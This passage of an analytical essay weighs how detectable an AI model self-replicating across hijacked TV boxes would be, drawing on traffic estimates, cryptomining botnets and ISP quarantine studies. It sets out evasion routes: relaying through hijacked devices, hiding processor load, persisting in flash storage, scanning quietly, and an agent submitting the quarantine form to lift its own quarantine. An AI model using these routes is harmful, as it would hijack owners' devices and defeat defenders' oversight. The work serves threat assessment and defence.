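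Suppose the width is 3,000, a plausible value for a model of Gemma's size, and each number takes two bytes. Each box except the last then sends 6 kilobytes per token to the next one, and the last sends only the finished token back to the first. A model twice as wide would double the traffic.

At 0.39 tokens per second, each box sends about 2.3 kilobytes per second. Each box can send data faster while reading a prompt, because the first box can start on a new token while the others are still processing earlier ones. If all 15 were busy, they could read about 6 tokens per second, and each would send 35 kilobytes per second. That is still less than a twentieth of the 7.6 megabits per second that each Mirai device sent in the attack on OVH.

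The next table compares the totals with high-definition video at 7.6 megabits per second. All figures except the download are for data sent, and most boxes would receive about the same amount.

| Activity | Data per box | Same amount of video |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading the weights, once | 0.87 GB | 15 minutes |
| Writing text for a whole day | 200 MB | 3.5 minutes |
| One agent task with 200,000 new tokens | 1.2 GB | 21 minutes |
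| Flooding a target for an hour, as a Mirai bot | 3.4 GB | 1 hour |

The agent task would take the group almost two days, so even 1.2 GB would be light traffic. If the boxes had no room for the cache and reprocessed the whole history in every round, each would send 60 GB, but spread over nearly three weeks.

The traffic's pattern reveals more than its volume. A TV box mostly receives data from large video companies, but one sharing Gemma would send messages of the same size to the same stranger's home every 2.6 seconds, day and night. Encryption would hide the messages' content but not their timing.

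An internet provider that checked its traffic records could see a direct connection between homes that stayed active around the clock. Many providers record a small sample of the packets that cross their networks. Each token would need about five packets, so a hijacked box that generated text all day would send about 168,000. A provider that recorded one packet in a thousand would capture about 170 of them. Games, video calls and file sharing also connect homes directly, but rarely all day and night.

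False alarms would make it hard to act on such a pattern. Suppose a provider has 3 million customers, 3,000 of them infected, and its detector catches 90% of infections but also flags 1% of clean homes. It would flag about 2,700 infected homes and 30,000 clean ones, so only about one in twelve flagged customers would have an infected device. Mirai was much easier to identify because its scans contained a distinctive number.

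The boxes would also have trouble reaching each other, because home routers usually block incoming connections. A group could pass its messages through a relay server, but then the relay's owner would see all the traffic, and shutting down the relay would stop the group. The operator could avoid this by relaying through hijacked devices that accept incoming connections, and Kimwolf's operators already have many of these.

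The claim that such a network would be very easy to detect is therefore too strong. To find it from traffic alone, a provider would have to search for this particular pattern and either tolerate or check many false alarms.

### The download and the host of the weights

Each box has to receive its weights before it can do any of this. According to TechRadar, Anthropic expects replicators to face a trade-off between stealth and speed, because sending several gigabytes to newly infected devices would be noticeable. The trade-off seems mild for a group of TV boxes. At one megabit per second, each box would receive its 0.87 GB in just under two hours, while Anthropic estimates that Gemma would need at least 71 hours to complete the set-up. Sending a 4.5 GB model to a single device at that rate would take 10 hours, a more serious delay for Qwen3.5-9B, which might otherwise finish the set-up in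 28 hours.

A worm could download the model weights again from a public hub instead of carrying them along, as Anthropic suggests in a passage quoted by Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026). A hub such as Hugging Face could see which IP addresses request a file and could block the file or require a login.

The hub hosting the model would probably notice a replicator only late. After ten doublings, the replicator would have about 1,000 groups, or 15,000 boxes, and would have downloaded about 13 terabytes. This could look like a thousand hobbyists each downloading a popular model once. With two million boxes, the total would reach 1,700 terabytes, and many boxes would have requested only a fifteenth of the model, which would be unusual for a hobbyist. If the boxes copied the weights from one another instead, the hub might see only a single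 download.

### Mining malware as a precedent

Malware that mines cryptocurrency is the closest precedent for heavy computation on hijacked machines. A miner repeats a calculation as often as it can, and criminals have favored Monero because ordinary processors can mine it. The table lists three botnets that security companies measured.

| Botnet | Machines | How long it ran | How defenders found or measured it |
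|---|---|---|---|
| Smominru | More than 526,000 Windows computers, probably mostly servers | At least from May 2017 to January 2018 | Proofpoint and its partners redirected some of its traffic to their own servers |
| ADB.Miner | More than 5,000 Android devices within about a day, including many TV boxes | Began spreading at the end of January 2018 | The Chinese company Qihoo 360 saw a surge in scans |
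| Retadup | About 850,000 Windows computers cleaned | About two years, until July 2019 | Avast studied the malware, and French police took over its command server |

Smominru and Retadup show that hundreds of thousands of machines can do heavy work for many months without their owners stopping it. Retadup's miner paused while Windows' Task Manager was open, so an owner who checked why her computer was slow would have seen nothing unusual. A model could hide its processor load the same way, but it would have to unload its weights to hide its memory use.

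ADB.Miner is closer to a replicator. It entered Android devices through the same kind of open debugging connection that Anthropic used in its copying trial. Its scans led to its discovery within days, and the mining played little part. A replicator that scanned as aggressively for new devices would be discovered in the same way, even if running its model attracted little notice.

These cases may give a distorted picture, since nobody can count the miners that defenders never found. Miners also differ from language models in important ways, above all in memory use. In 2018, mining Monero took about 2 MB per thread, so a miner with four threads used about a hundredth of the memory that a box sharing Gemma would need. Monero changed its mining method in late 2019, and mining now takes more than 2 GB at full speed, or about 256 MB in a much slower mode. Current miners are therefore a better comparison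 for small models, though most of the evidence in the table comes from miners that used the old method.

A miner can also run at a fifth of its speed and still earn a fifth of the money, while an agent slowed this much may find that a password has changed before it finishes. Mining computers work independently, so an operator who loses one in fifteen loses a fifteenth of the income, whereas a group of boxes sharing Gemma stops until the missing box is replaced. However, miners usually report to a mining pool, a service that combines their work, which boxes sharing a model don't need. A network administrator can block the addresses of known pools.

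### Quarantining infected customers

Internet providers can look for infections and also identify which customer is using each address. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) found that almost 88% of the addresses infected with Mirai belonged to broadband providers. *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* (Noroozian) adds that many hijacked devices are the providers' own routers, which may give them a reason to act.

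Çetin and colleagues worked with a European internet provider with several million customers. The provider quarantined customers with infected devices in what it called a walled garden. These customers could still reach 41 approved sites for things like antivirus software, email and banking. When they tried to open any other site, they saw a notice about the infection and instructions for removing it.

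From November 2017 to April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 newly reported customers to quarantine, an email with the same kind of advice, or no notification for 14 days.

| Treatment | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine and notice | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notification | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

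The researchers tracked infections with decoy devices, a network telescope and reports from the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation. A customer who disappeared from these sources could still be infected, so the researchers kept watching for another 21 days and did not count customers as clean if they reappeared in that time.

About 3 of the 40 quarantined customers were still infected after two weeks, compared with 11 of the 43 who received no notification. The groups were small, but a difference this large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. An earlier group of 97 quarantined customers, whom the researchers had not assigned at random, did almost as well, with 88% cleaning up their devices. Email made no measurable difference. Of the 16 email recipients who gave interviews, only half remembered getting the message.

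Quarantine worked even though many customers misunderstood the problem. About a third of quarantined customers mentioned running a virus scanner, but a scanner on a PC cannot clean a camera. About 40% mentioned disconnecting a device, which does stop the infection.

Mirai disappears when a device restarts, which probably explains the 74% in the group without notification. Çetin and colleagues confirmed that restarting removes Mirai by infecting seven devices and restarting them, which left all seven clean. When the researchers put them back online, Mirai infected six again, with average times to reinfection ranging from 2 to 47 minutes. In real homes, however, only 5 of the 97 customers from the earlier group showed signs of infection again within five months. The researchers could not explain the difference.

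Noroozian concludes that quarantining works but is costly. About half of the quarantined customers in the study called the help desk, compared with 3 of the 40 who only got an email. Some quarantined customers said they could not work, and 6 of the 137 threatened to cancel their contracts. The provider bears these costs, while most of the benefit goes to the people the botnet would have attacked.

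The network telescope typically recorded about 150 infected addresses a day among the provider's customers, but the provider acted only on Shadowserver reports, which covered about a tenth of them. The 92% success rate therefore applies only to infections that Shadowserver had already detected.

### Whether a program that can adapt would change the result

La Nouvelle Tribune reports that Anthropic uses 92% and 74% as evidence that defenders can respond to a replicator. Both figures could be lower for a program that can adapt. Çetin and colleagues expected the high clean-up rates to change once attackers found a way to stay on devices after a restart.

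A replicator would have good reason to do this, since losing its weights would mean downloading them again. It could keep them in the box's flash storage and set itself to start whenever the box does. An investigator could then find the file, but few owners would look for it. Malware that came with the box can be even harder to remove, because it may be part of the system software that a factory reset restores.

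TV boxes may also restart less often than the devices in the study, since many people leave them plugged in. On the provider's business network, where more devices probably ran all the time, only 58% of infections disappeared within 14 days without notification, and the median infection lasted 198 hours.

Detection would also be harder. All three of the study's data sources depended largely on Mirai's noisy behavior, and an agent could choose its targets more carefully. SC Media notes that a slow spread could make an AI botnet difficult to detect, but lists network monitoring and quarantine among the possible defenses.

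Quarantined customers could restore their own connection by filling in a form about how they had fixed the problem, and the provider could not check whether their answers were true. An agent on the home network could perhaps fill in the form and end the quarantine itself. This would not work indefinitely, because the provider withdrew the option after two further quarantines within 30 days.

Quarantining a box immediately stops it from exchanging messages with the other 14, even if the device is never cleaned, and the group stops unless it finds a replacement. A small model on a single quarantined box could keep running and attack other devices in the same home, but not targets elsewhere.

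The number of infected homes that providers find each day therefore matters more than how well owners clean up their devices. If providers quarantined 10% of the infected boxes every day, in addition to the 9% a day that dropped out of Mirai without any notification, the combined loss would be about 18% a day. If groups could replace missing boxes quickly, the version of Gemma that needs 150 hours per set-up would shrink by more than two-fifths each round. The 71-hour version would grow by only about 10% per round, but Qwen3.5-9B at its fastest would still grow by more than half. Providers would find it much harder to detect a tenth of the boxes every day if the boxes did not scan like Mirai.

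### The UK ban on default passwords

Defenders can also reduce the number of devices that are easy to hijack. Engadget reports that Anthropic points to the United Kingdom, which has banned easily guessable default passwords on IoT devices under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) Act. Since April 2024, each device must have its own password or let the user choose one, and manufacturers must state how long they will provide security updates.

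This would stop Mirai's password guessing on any device that follows the rules. A random password of eight lowercase letters and digits has 2.8 trillion possible values, and learning one camera's password would not help an attacker guess another's.

Engadget gives no figures on whether infections have fallen as a result. Any effect would be gradual, because the rules apply to products on sale, not those already in homes. If devices last seven years on average and people replace them at a steady rate, only about a third of those in use in late 2026 would have been sold under the rules. A simple count of infections would also reflect changes in which botnets were active as well as the effect of the ban.

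The password rule does little about the most important weaknesses in TV boxes. Banning default passwords does not secure a debugging connection that requires no password, and a unique password does not remove malware that was on the box when the customer bought it. Kimwolf and BadBox 2.0 show how many devices attackers can hijack through these two weaknesses.
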